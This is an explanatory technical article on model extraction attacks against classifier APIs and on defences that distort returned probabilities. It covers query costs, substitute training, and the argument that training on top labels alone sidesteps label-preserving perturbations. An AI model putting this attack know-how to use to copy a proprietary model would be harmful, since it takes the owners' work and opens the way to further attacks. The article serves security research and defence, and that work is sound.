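# Hard-label model extraction and the limits of prediction-perturbation defences

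## Copying a classifier through its query interface

A model extraction attack, also called model stealing, builds a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The usual target is a model offered as a cloud service. The company that trained it keeps the model and the training data on its own servers and sells access through a query interface. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and receives a prediction. Each input and its prediction form a labelled training example, so a customer who collects enough of them can train a model on them. The deployed model is called the victim model, and the copy is called the substitute model. Most research on model extraction concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes.

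Owners worry first about losing money, because they pay for data and training up front and earn the cost back by charging for queries. An attacker with a good substitute can stop paying for queries or, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) describe in *Attackers Can Do Better*, open a cheaper rival service and draw customers away.

The other worry is that the attacker can prepare further attacks on a local copy, reading every weight and running any number of trials unobserved. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured how much this helps with a privacy attack that reconstructs faces from a face-recognition model's training set. Reconstructing 40 people's faces directly from the victim model would have taken about 800,000 queries. Extracting the model first took 41,216, and the faces reconstructed from the copy looked the same as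 those reconstructed from the victim. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, write that a successful extraction also enables attacks with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them.

### What the interface returns

For each input, a neural-network classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

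pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so that every pᵢ is positive and together they sum to 1. Suppose a three-class model gives a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. Softmax yields 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. This full probability vector is the soft label of the photograph. The index of its largest entry, the argmax, is the hard label: cat. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

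The provider decides how much of the classifier's output the customer sees. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of output. The table also includes rounding, another way to limit what the provider returns.

| Level of output | Reply for the example photograph |
|---|---|
| Logits | cat 3.0, dog 2.0, truck −1.0 |
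| Full probability vector | cat 0.721, dog 0.265, truck 0.013 |
| Rounded scores, one decimal | cat 0.7, dog 0.3, truck 0.0 |
| Top-k scores, k = 2 | cat 0.721, dog 0.265 |
| Label and score | cat 0.721 |
| Label only | cat |

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that the commercial services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values. In 2021, *Black-Box Dissector*, a paper on label-only attacks, described real interfaces as usually returning only the top few scores or the top class. A provider can also return the full vector of scores but deliberately distort them, as perturbation defences do.

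### The extraction loop

The attacker first collects unlabelled inputs, such as photographs from the internet. They send these to the victim classifier, up to a query budget set by the price of queries or the time they are willing to spend, and store each input with its output. Then they choose an architecture for the substitute, often a network already trained on public images, and adjust its weights until its outputs resemble the stored ones.

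Cross-entropy measures the resemblance. If y is the victim's answer to an input and q is the substitute's probability vector for the same input, the loss is

H(y, q) = −Σₖ yₖ log qₖ

and training lowers its average over all the stored pairs. With soft labels, y is the victim's probability vector, and the loss is smallest when q equals it. With hard labels, y is a vector with a 1 at the top class and 0 elsewhere. The sum then shrinks to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability that the substitute gives to that class.

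Many attackers query the target and retrain their substitute over several rounds, using the current substitute to choose the next queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out that this is active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples it wants labelled. In their simplest case, the inputs are points on a line, with one class to the left of a hidden threshold and the other to the right. Locating the threshold to within an error ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random points, but only about log(1/ε) with binary search. For an error of one in a thousand, binary search needs about ten queries instead of roughly a thousand.

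Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack its modern form, and their strongest version required no training. Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, computes the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + β))) from an input x with d features. An attacker who sees the probability can invert the formula to get a linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. Since there are d + 1 unknowns, d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. This took 41 queries on average on the study's two-class data sets. The researchers also attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service. There they copied a digit classifier with 650 queries, at a cost of seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every tested input. When they removed the probabilities from the responses, extraction still achieved over 99% agreement on the logistic regressions but took 827 queries on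 average.

Equation-solving of this kind does not carry over to large image classifiers, but Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) showed in *Knockoff Nets* that the plain query-and-train loop does. Their attacker did not know the victim's architecture, its training data or even what the output classes meant. The victims were four networks that recognised everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease. The attacker sent each network 60,000 random pictures from a public collection and trained a substitute on the returned probability vectors. The substitutes reached between 0.81 and 0.96 of their victims' accuracy. The bird substitute scored 68.0% against the victim's 76.5%, although only about 1% of the 200 bird classes appeared among the categories of the query pictures. The eye-disease result is weaker than its ratio of 0.82 suggests, since random guessing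 among five equally common grades gives about a third of that victim's accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial face-analysis service with $30 worth of queries, and the copy reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's performance.

### What the attacker has to work with

Attacks assume different resources, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing what they were. The most obvious is the query budget. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of image-recognition services at one to two dollars per thousand queries. At that rate, 60,000 queries cost $60 to $120, and several million cost thousands of dollars.

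The attacker's choice of inputs also matters. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 44 published attacks on image classifiers by the inputs used, counting some attacks more than once. About half used pictures from an unrelated domain, a third used the victim's original data, and 27% used artificial images. Only 18% used other pictures of the same kind as the victim's. They consider attacks with such pictures highly plausible, given how many images are freely available, and potentially the most threatening to owners. Attacks with purely artificial inputs usually need millions of queries. A victim model returns a prediction even for out-of-distribution queries, which are inputs unlike anything it was trained to classify.

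Related images help even when the attacker never sends them to the victim. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the training images of a CIFAR-10 classifier (ten classes of small colour photographs) without their labels, and let it query the victim on only 250 of them. Ordinary training on the 250 answers gave 53% accuracy. A semi-supervised method, which also learns from the remaining unlabelled images, gave 88%, against 95.75% for the victim. Giving the attacker the victim's own training images is a generous assumption, but the gap shows how much unlabelled images can help when queries are limited.

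Knowing the victim's architecture matters less. Most of the 44 attacks worked with a substitute whose design differed from the victim's. In *Knockoff Nets*, the common designs ResNet-34 and VGG-16 copied each other about equally well, while a much smaller and older network did worst.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

How good a copy is depends on what the attacker wants from it. Jagielski and colleagues separate three goals.

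Task accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the substitute gives the true class. When measured on the victim's test set, it is called extraction accuracy. A thief who wants to sell predictions needs only high task accuracy and gains nothing by reproducing the victim's mistakes.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the substitute and the victim predict the same class, whether or not that class is correct. It matters to an attacker who wants to develop an attack on the substitute and then use it on the victim. In older work, Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for what is now called fidelity.

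Functional equivalence requires the two models to agree on every possible input, including inputs that no user would ever send.

A small example separates accuracy from fidelity. Take ten test inputs, two classes, and a victim that gets eight of them right.

| | Inputs 1–2 | Inputs 3–8 | Inputs 9–10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | right | right | wrong | 80% | – |
| Substitute A | right | right | wrong | 80% | 100% |
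| Substitute B | wrong | right | right | 80% | 60% |

Both substitutes would sell equally well, but an attacker who used B to predict the victim's behaviour would be wrong on four out of ten inputs.

In practice the two measures tend to rise together, because a substitute copies the victim's correct answers much more easily than its errors. Oliynyk and colleagues found this in label-only attacks on three victims, and concluded that a more accurate victim permits higher fidelity. Randomness in training also limits fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes for a classifier of clothing images with full knowledge of its training set-up, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Fidelity stayed near 93.4%. Even with both matched to the victim's, it reached only 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small variations. The limit varies with the task.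 The clothing models were about 90% accurate, but on pictures of house numbers, where the victim was 97.4% accurate, the same researchers reached a fidelity of 97.6%.

Models with high fidelity to the victim can still disagree on individual cases. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then generated thousands of slight variants of the substitute, all with high fidelity to the victim. Some variants contradicted the extracted substitute on 8 to 10% of the people. This disagreement hardly matters to someone who needs only good average performance, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know how the victim would treat a particular applicant.

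Ordinary training cannot produce a functionally equivalent copy, so attackers who want one try to recover the weights directly. Queries can at best identify the function, not the exact weights, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, in a network whose units output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. In the worst case, even identifying the function is impractical. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that respond only on a minute fraction of the input space. With 8-bit pixel values, a two-layer network 30 units wide can require on the order of 10²⁴ queries. Networks trained on real tasks need not be this hard to extract, and practical attacks depend on that.

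### Why probabilities carry more than labels

The probabilities a classifier gives to the losing classes show which classes resemble each other. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) use the example of a picture of a BMW, for which a good model gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than that of "carrot". They used such information for knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Extraction is distillation without permission from the teacher's owner, and usually without the teacher's training data.

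Suppose the substitute gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each of the substitute's logits is qₖ − yₖ, where qₖ is the substitute's probability for class k and yₖ is the label's value for that class. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its slope. The victim's soft label (0.721, 0.265, 0.013) therefore pushes cat up by 0.121, dog down by 0.035 and truck down by 0.087, each multiplied by the step size, so truck falls most. The hard label (1, 0, 0) pushes cat up by 0.4, dog down by 0.3 and truck down by 0.1, so dog falls most, even though the victim gives dog a much higher probability than truck. A substitute trained on hard labels has to learn that cats resemble dogs from many separate queries near the border between the two classes.

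Hinton and colleagues measured the benefit of soft outputs on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the soft outputs of a large network, which made 67. They also trained a small network on data with every 3 removed. After they corrected a single constant, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave them on images of other digits. A speech recogniser trained on 3% of the data reached 57.0% test accuracy with soft targets and 44.5% with hard targets. The hard targets in these experiments were the data set's labels, not the large network's top class, so the gaps only roughly indicate how much an attacker loses by seeing only the top class.

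When the teacher is very confident, the informative probabilities are too small to affect the loss. Distillation corrects for this by dividing both networks' logits by a temperature T before softmax, and a T above 1 enlarges the small probabilities. An attacker who sees only probabilities can get the same effect by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. Jagielski and colleagues did this with T = 1.5.

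Orekondy and colleagues tested extraction with progressively less detailed replies from their 256-class object model. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals left 0.99 of the original accuracy, returning only the top five scores left 0.96, and returning the top two left 0.91. Returning only the label left between 0.76 and 0.84. *Black-Box Dissector* illustrates the lost information with an out-of-distribution query, a general photograph sent to a bird classifier. The classifier gave Anna's hummingbird 0.136 and common yellowthroat 0.117, but the hard label is just the hummingbird, with no sign that the scores were close. In the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, every study that tried both kinds of output got better substitutes from probabilities than from labels.

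## Defences that distort the returned probabilities

Probabilities are better training data than labels, so a model's owner can try to make them less useful for copying the model. Withholding them would hurt honest customers, who also use them. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that acts only when the classifier's confidence passes a threshold. A prediction-perturbation defence therefore still returns a full probability vector, but alters it so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing.

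Researchers developed the main designs between 2016 and 2022 and tested them mostly against attackers who trained on the returned probabilities without altering them. Later attacks have superseded several of the results.

### Harm under constraints

Let y be the clean probability vector for a query and ỹ the vector that the defender returns. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, set out the defender's task as a constrained optimisation. In outline it reads:

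maximise harm(ỹ, y)

subject to

- ỹₖ ≥ 0 for every class k, and Σₖ ỹₖ = 1
- Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε
- argmaxₖ ỹₖ = argmaxₖ yₖ

The first line of constraints requires a valid probability vector. The defender's budget ε limits the L1 distortion, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and returned probabilities. Any probability taken from one class has to go to another, so the distortion is twice the amount moved and cannot exceed 2. The last constraint keeps the top class unchanged, but some defences omit this constraint.

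"Harm" means damage to the attacker's training. The defender cannot compute it exactly without knowing the attacker's network, and the mechanisms below differ mostly in what they use instead.

Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with four classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Returned | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Change | −0.15 | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

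The sizes of the changes add up to a distortion of 0.80. Cat is still the top class, but the order of the other three is reversed, so truck moves from least likely to second most likely.

The distorted vector harms the substitute by changing its training updates. Suppose the substitute currently gives this photograph probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.20 for fox and 0.10 for truck. Before scaling by the step size, the clean vector would raise the logit for cat by 0.15, lower fox by 0.10 and truck by 0.05, and leave dog unchanged. The returned vector instead lowers dog by 0.25, raises truck by 0.25, and leaves cat and fox unchanged. After many such answers, the substitute learns to associate cats with trucks. A customer who reads only the top class sees no change, but one who relies on the confidence sees 0.40 instead of 0.55.

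A label-preserving perturbation leaves the top class unchanged on every query. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) contrast such defences with accuracy-constrained ones, which only have to keep the victim's average accuracy on its normal inputs above a chosen threshold. An accuracy-constrained defence is label-changing because it may return a wrong top class for some queries. Researchers still work on both kinds. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) prove that their perturbation never changes the top class.

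### Rounding and truncation

The simplest defences round the probabilities, or return only the top few or the label alone. This removes detail but is not meant to mislead.

Coarse rounding can also create ties for the top class. In an example from Tang and colleagues, rounding to one decimal turns (0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31) into (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so the third class now ties with the two that were ahead of it. Small rounding errors also add up when there are many classes. If every entry is below 0.05, they all round to zero, a distortion of 1.00. Tang and colleagues recorded that maximum on classifiers with 100 to 256 classes.

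Returning only the label distorts the probabilities even more. For the cat photograph, it is equivalent to returning the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), which has an L1 distance of 0.90 from the clean vector. This is further than the deliberately misleading vector in the table, even though the label isn't misleading. L1 distortion measures how far the probabilities have moved, which is only a rough guide to what a customer loses.

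Rounding does little against neural-network extraction. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that rounding to two decimals did not affect any tested attack, and that the best substitute accuracy rose by 0.55% on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the paper's own attack but did not stop it. Tang and colleagues found that rounding to one decimal lowered the accuracy of a substitute for a 256-class object classifier from 83.0% to 79.5%, and of one for a bird classifier from 71.3% to 63.3%.

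Providers still truncated the probabilities they returned. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) found that the language-model interfaces of OpenAI and AI21 returned only 2% and 0.03% of the available probabilities, respectively. They argued that this withheld useful information from honest users and made the models harder for outsiders to examine. They favoured active perturbation because a provider could share more probabilities if the shared values were poor data for training a copy.

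### Reverse Sigmoid

An early defence of this active kind is a small layer that processes the probabilities after softmax. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, compute each returned probability as

ỹₖ = α [ yₖ − β ( s(γ · s⁻¹(yₖ)) − ½ ) ]

Here s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function and s⁻¹(y) = log(y/(1 − y)) is its inverse. The number β sets the size of the perturbation, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the vector so that it sums to 1. The subtracted term is positive for probabilities above one half and negative for those below, so large probabilities shrink and small ones grow before rescaling.

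The effect depends on the confidence of the victim model's prediction. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the cat photograph's vector flattens to (0.42, 0.27, 0.16, 0.15) and keeps its order. A confident prediction of (0.97, 0.02, 0.009, 0.001) becomes (0.52, 0.13, 0.15, 0.20), and the least likely class moves to second place. This happens because the curve from clean to returned values falls before it rises. Two different clean probabilities can then give the same output, so an attacker who tries to invert the formula faces up to 2ᴷ combinations for K classes.

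Lee and colleagues intended to keep the top class unchanged, but the approximate formula does not guarantee it. On five of their six data sets, the protected model agreed with the original on at least 99% of inputs. On CIFAR-10 the agreement was 85%, although accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%.

The attacker knew the victim's architecture, had unlabelled examples of the right kind, and trained a substitute on the probability vectors returned for up to 19,200 queries. The defence cut the substitute's accuracy by at least 20% or forced the attacker to use up to 64 times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, agreement between substitute and victim fell from 82% to 40%.

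The factor of 64 comes from comparing two attacks on handwritten digits. An attacker with undistorted probabilities reached 97% agreement using 300 examples, while a label-only attacker reached 96% using 19,200. The factor therefore measures how much the probabilities helped an attacker before any defence distorted them. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 gave a factor of four.

Lee and colleagues tested a label-only attacker against the defence. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78% agreement, while the best of their other defence-aware attackers, which trained a small network to undo the distortion, reached 22%. They had expected the labels to remain usable. Their stated aim was to make the probabilities worthless, so that an attacker would have to use the labels and make more queries.

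### Prediction Poisoning

Reverse Sigmoid applies the same curve to every query. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) instead selects each perturbation for its effect on the attacker's gradient, which determines the direction in which a training step moves the substitute's weights.

Let G be a matrix with one row per class, where row k is the gradient of the substitute's log-probability for class k with respect to all its weights. Training on the clean vector moves the weights along Gᵀy, and training on the returned vector moves them along Gᵀỹ. The defence, called MAD for "maximizing angular deviation", looks for the ỹ that maximises

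‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two directions. An angle of zero does no harm, and beyond 90 degrees a small step makes the fit to the clean answer worse. In the cat example, the pushes on the four logits are (0.15, 0, −0.10, −0.05) for the clean vector and (0, −0.25, 0, 0.25) for the returned one. They are about 101 degrees apart.

The defender has no access to the attacker's weights, so Orekondy and colleagues computed G on a stand-in network. Fixed random weights worked best. For each class, their solver tests the vector that puts all the probability on that class. It selects the one whose gradient deviates most and mixes it with the clean vector as far as the budget allows.

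If the search picks truck with a budget of 0.80, the mixture is (0.32, 0.17, 0.06, 0.45) and truck becomes the top class. Plain MAD is therefore a label-changing defence. The MAD-argmax variant adds the top-class constraint, so it searches only among vectors in which no class has a higher probability than cat. For example, mixing towards an even split between cat and truck gives (0.51, 0.03, 0.01, 0.45).

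Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks, each using 50,000 queries. One was the Knockoff Nets attack with unrelated pictures, and the other three generated queries by altering a small set of suitable images. They reported that MAD increased the attacker's error by a factor of up to 85. Such factors look most dramatic where the error starts near zero. On handwritten digits, MAD reduced the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets substitute from 99.1% to 69.8%, which multiplies its error by 34, and lowered the victim's accuracy by less than one point. On the harder bird classifier, the substitute's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's fell by two points.

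In a further experiment, the researchers gave the defender exact knowledge of the attacker's weights at every step. Even then, with a distortion budget of 1.0, the perturbation turned the gradient by only 24.9 degrees on average, enough to slow training but not to reverse it. The average passed 90 degrees only with a budget of 2.0, the largest possible, which allows the defender to replace the prediction entirely.

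Training on the top label alone was the most effective attacker countermeasure tested, ahead of alternatives that included other architectures, other optimisers and repeated queries. Against the label-preserving defences, MAD-argmax and Reverse Sigmoid, it restored the substitute's full original performance in the best case. Under plain MAD, the substitute remained nine percentage points below its undefended accuracy.

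### Gradient Redirection

MAD has two limitations. It can only turn the gradient away from the true direction, and computing G takes one backward pass through the stand-in network for every class. Mazeika and colleagues addressed both by letting the defender choose a target direction z in weight space and solving

maximise ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩

over valid probability vectors within the L1 budget. There is no top-class constraint.

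This problem is much easier than the one in MAD. The objective equals Σₖ ỹₖ(Gz)ₖ, so each class has a fixed value per unit of probability. A greedy algorithm moves ε/2 of probability from the least valuable classes to the most valuable one. Mazeika and colleagues prove that the result is optimal and that the algorithm takes on the order of n log n steps for n classes. Double backpropagation computes all the class values with roughly the compute of three extra forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

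Suppose again that the budget is 0.80 and truck has the highest value. If dog and fox have the lowest values, the returned vector is (0.55, 0, 0, 0.45) and cat still has the highest probability. If cat has the lowest value, the vector is (0.15, 0.30, 0.10, 0.45) and the label changes to truck.

The full defence, GRAD², uses the same z for every query, a vector with a 1 for every weight. This direction has no particular meaning for the task, but because it never changes, the perturbations on different queries add up, whereas perturbations that each oppose their own query's gradient can cancel out. In tests where the defender could see the attacker's network, Mazeika and colleagues used other choices of z to make substitutes give a chosen answer on a secret image, which would let an owner recognise a stolen copy.

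GRAD² also replaces the random stand-in with a network trained on the attacker's queries. Its experiments assume that all those queries arrive before the attacker starts training. Khaled and colleagues objected that a deployed service would need enough hardware to train this extra network.

The attackers used Knockoff Nets-style attacks, querying the victim with either unrelated images or images that matched its classes. For a one-point loss in the victim's accuracy, GRAD² raised the error of a CIFAR-10 substitute trained on matching images from 9% to 16.4%, which still left the substitute more than 83% accurate. MAD raised the error to 12.6% for the same loss.

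Mazeika and colleagues tested GRAD² against label-only attackers on the two CIFAR data sets, using unrelated pictures. These attackers began with higher error than attackers who used the probabilities, but lost less accuracy as the defence became more aggressive. Because the label-only attackers had higher error in most settings, Mazeika and colleagues count GRAD² as robust to this countermeasure.

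### Adaptive Misinformation

All the defences so far distort the answers of honest customers and attackers alike. Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to separate them by their inputs. They observed that existing attacks relied on out-of-distribution queries, on which the victim's highest probability tends to be low. Their defence blends the victim's answer f(x) with that of a second network f̂(x), which they trained to be wrong:

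ỹ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here y_max is the highest clean probability, τ is a threshold, and ν controls how sharply the blend changes. The defence sets ν to 1,000, which makes the blend practically a switch. The wrong network's share of the answer rises from less than 1% when y_max is 0.005 above τ to more than 99% when it is 0.005 below.

The cat photograph gets its clean vector at a threshold of 0.5 but the misinformation at 0.7, even if it is an honest customer's blurry picture. Raising the threshold therefore increases the number of customers who receive wrong answers.

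Kariyappa and Qureshi trained a network to be reliably wrong by replacing f̂(x) with 1 − f̂(x) in the cross-entropy loss, which makes the loss smallest when the true class gets zero probability. They also trained the victim to give nearly uniform probabilities on a set of unrelated images, so that the threshold would better separate the two kinds of query.

The Adaptive Misinformation paper reports that its defence reduced the substitute's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing the victim's by less than 0.5%. It tested the defence against a Knockoff Nets attacker with 50,000 unrelated pictures and another attacker who generated inputs from 150 suitable images. The most striking comparison with Prediction Poisoning, an older defence, was on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, where the substitute reached 14.3% accuracy under Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning. However,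 both defences lowered the victim's accuracy on that classifier from 98.2% to about 91%, a much larger loss than 0.5%.

In tests against the defence, label-only training gave worse results for the attacker who used unrelated images, but sometimes gave better results for the attacker who generated inputs.

Adaptive Misinformation depends on the attacker lacking suitable data. An attacker whose pictures resemble those of ordinary customers mostly gets clean answers. When Mazeika and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with matching pictures, at a setting that lowered the victim's accuracy by one point, it raised the error of the attacker's substitute model only from 9% to 10.4%. The assumption that attackers lack suitable data is most plausible for specialised material such as medical scans.

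### A comparison on equal terms

Khaled and colleagues pointed out that Reverse Sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation are versions of one formula, ỹ = N(a·f(x) + b·r). The vector r is the noise, a and b set the proportions, and N rescales the result to sum to 1. In Reverse Sigmoid, r is the sigmoid term, and in Adaptive Misinformation it is the output of the network trained to give wrong answers. Their own defence, Deception, combines the two by adding the Reverse Sigmoid noise only when the victim's highest probability exceeds a threshold.

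They then compared the mechanisms on the same hardware. The table shows the error of a Knockoff Nets substitute trained with 50,000 queries, with the victim's accuracy loss limited to one point and the distortion to 0.9. The times are for the CIFAR-100 victim.

| Defence | Substitute's error, CIFAR-100 | Substitute's error, birds | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 61.1% | 0.09 ms |
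| Reverse Sigmoid | 64.2% | 83.8% | 0.10 ms |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 59.8% | 88.9% | 0.14 ms |
| Prediction Poisoning (MAD) | 60.3% | 77.1% | 499 ms |
| Gradient Redirection (GRAD²) | 60.8% | 82.0% | 22 ms |
| Deception | 70.3% | 85.6% | 0.09 ms |

On these two victims, Reverse Sigmoid, a fixed formula that takes little compute, did more damage than either gradient-based method, and MAD took half a second per query. But every attacker in the study trained on the returned probabilities, so the ranking measures only how well each defence works against attackers who rely on them. The order could be different for attackers who use only the labels.

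The more recent *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more deliberate about letting the label change. It adds independent Gaussian noise to each logit, but only for accounts that the provider has flagged as suspicious. In the example, the logits for cat and dog differ by log(0.55/0.30), or about 0.61, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would put dog above cat about one time in five.

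*Caliber*'s main contribution is a way to choose the amount of noise. Dividing the noise by the model's typical gap between its top two logits makes different models respond similarly, so a provider can pick a target accuracy and calculate the noise that produces it. Across more than thirty combinations of model and data set, Wang and colleagues hit their targets with average relative errors of 0.6 to 1.4%. They argue that a provider can flag accounts more readily with this method, because a customer flagged by mistake keeps the account but gets less accurate answers.

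## Why a distortion that keeps the top label does not affect a label-only attacker

MAD-argmax never changes the victim's top class, and Reverse Sigmoid seldom does. An attacker can respond to such a defence by taking the top class from each answer and throwing the probabilities away. They then collect the same labels that an undefended victim would have given them. The argument has three premises:

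- On every query the attacker sends, the returned vector has the same top class as the clean vector.
- The attacker trains only on that top class.
- The interface influences the training only through the pairs of inputs and labels.

Suppose the attacker sends the inputs x₁ to x_N and trains a substitute on the pairs (xᵢ, argmaxₖ ỹₖ(xᵢ)). Because the distortion keeps the top class, each pair is identical to (xᵢ, argmaxₖ yₖ(xᵢ)), the pair that the clean vector would have given. The same training procedure with the same random seed therefore produces the same substitute as it would without the defence. With different seeds, the two substitutes differ only as much as two substitutes trained on an undefended victim's labels would.

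The size of the distortion does not matter as long as the top label stays the same. In the earlier example of the four-class cat photograph, the attacker records "cat" from both the clean vector and the distorted one.

The argument also covers attackers who choose their queries as they go. The first batch of queries does not depend on the victim, so its labels are the same with and without the defence. The substitute trained on that batch is therefore also the same, and it selects the same second batch, and so on until the query budget runs out. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, built an attack of this kind, in which a second network generates the query images. That network learns from the substitute's outputs, and the substitute learns from the victim's top class, so the attack never uses the victim's probabilities. They conclude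 that defences which perturb the probabilities but keep the top class fail against it.

### The hard-label baseline

The defence adds no protection against a label-only attacker, but the attacker's substitute may still be poor. An attacker with only fifty labels, for example, will train a poor substitute whether or not the victim has a defence. The substitute's quality has to be measured, using the hard-label baseline, which is the accuracy a substitute reaches when trained only on the undefended victim's hard labels, for a stated attack and query budget.

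An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and responds optimally, can always ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. A label-preserving perturbation therefore cannot push this attacker below the label-only baseline. It can remove at most the advantage that clean probabilities would give over labels. If an attacker would reach 80% with clean probabilities and 75% with labels, such a defence can lower the attacker's score by at most five points, even if a substitute trained on the distorted probabilities scores 10%.

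The size of that advantage varies greatly. Orekondy and colleagues measured it with a Knockoff Nets attacker before testing their own defence. Using labels alone lowered the substitute's accuracy by 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and by 23.4% on the classifier of 200 bird species, the largest drop they observed. *ES Attack*, which uses artificial queries, reports an average loss of 2.86% when the victim returned only the top class and its probability. In those experiments the restriction helped the defender much only on CIFAR-10, the reverse of what the Knockoff Nets results would suggest, so a baseline measured with one attack is a poor guide to another.

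In *The best defense is a good offense*, Kilcher and Hofmann (2017) changed each returned probability by as little as 0.003, in the direction that most enlarges the attacker's training gradient. On handwritten digits, the resulting substitute models did little better than guessing, although most would have exceeded 60% accuracy from the attacker's 150 initial labelled images alone. The top class stayed the same on over 99.9% of outputs. In a footnote, Kilcher and Hofmann concede that an attacker can turn the outputs back into plain labels, but argue that learning from labels is so much less effective that this "can be very costly".

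A year later, Lee and colleagues described label-only training as a lower bound on the best attack against any accuracy-preserving defence.

### The price of ignoring the scores

Lee and colleagues, citing Tramèr and colleagues, say that an attacker who falls back on labels alone needs 50 to 100 times as many queries as one who uses the probabilities. That factor comes from very simple models. On two-class linear models, a label-only attack that searches for points on the decision boundary took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations with the probabilities. On logistic regressions with more than two classes, label-only retraining needed 26,000 queries on average to reach 99.9% agreement, and equation-solving did as well or better with a hundredth as many.

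Both factors compare label-only attacks with an exact algebraic solution, which an attacker on a large image classifier does not have. Against such a classifier, probabilities only make ordinary training more efficient. Tramèr and colleagues also tried label-only extraction on small neural networks. With 108,200 queries per model, the copies matched the victim models on 99.16% of test inputs, though the researchers doubted that an attacker with a larger query budget would be better off than a paying customer.

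Lee and colleagues' measurements, a factor of 64 on handwritten digits and four on CIFAR-10, are closer to this case. Even with the factor of 64, the 19,200 labels in the digit experiment would cost only $19 to $192 at the price they give for image classification, $1 to $10 per thousand queries. The extra images may be harder to obtain than the extra queries, particularly for medical records or employees' faces, which Lee and colleagues mention as examples of scarce data.

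A label-only attacker has this disadvantage with or without the defence, so it does not weaken the argument. A label-preserving defence can impose the same disadvantage on an attacker who would otherwise have used clean probabilities.

### Where the premises can fail

The argument holds only if the top class stays the same on the attacker's queries, which a good score on the victim's test set does not guarantee. Adaptive Misinformation, for example, leaves most ordinary inputs unchanged but falsifies the labels of many out-of-distribution queries, so the argument does not apply to it. The argument also does not strictly apply to Reverse Sigmoid on CIFAR-10, where some labels changed.

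Experiments support this argument when the defence leaves most labels unchanged. Kariyappa and Qureshi attacked Reverse Sigmoid with label-only training and found it only marginally better than no defence, whether the attacker used unrelated images or generated queries from a few suitable ones. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) proposes a defence that changes how the victim model is trained instead of filtering its outputs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did extremely well against a Knockoff Nets attacker who used soft labels but poorly against one who used hard labels.

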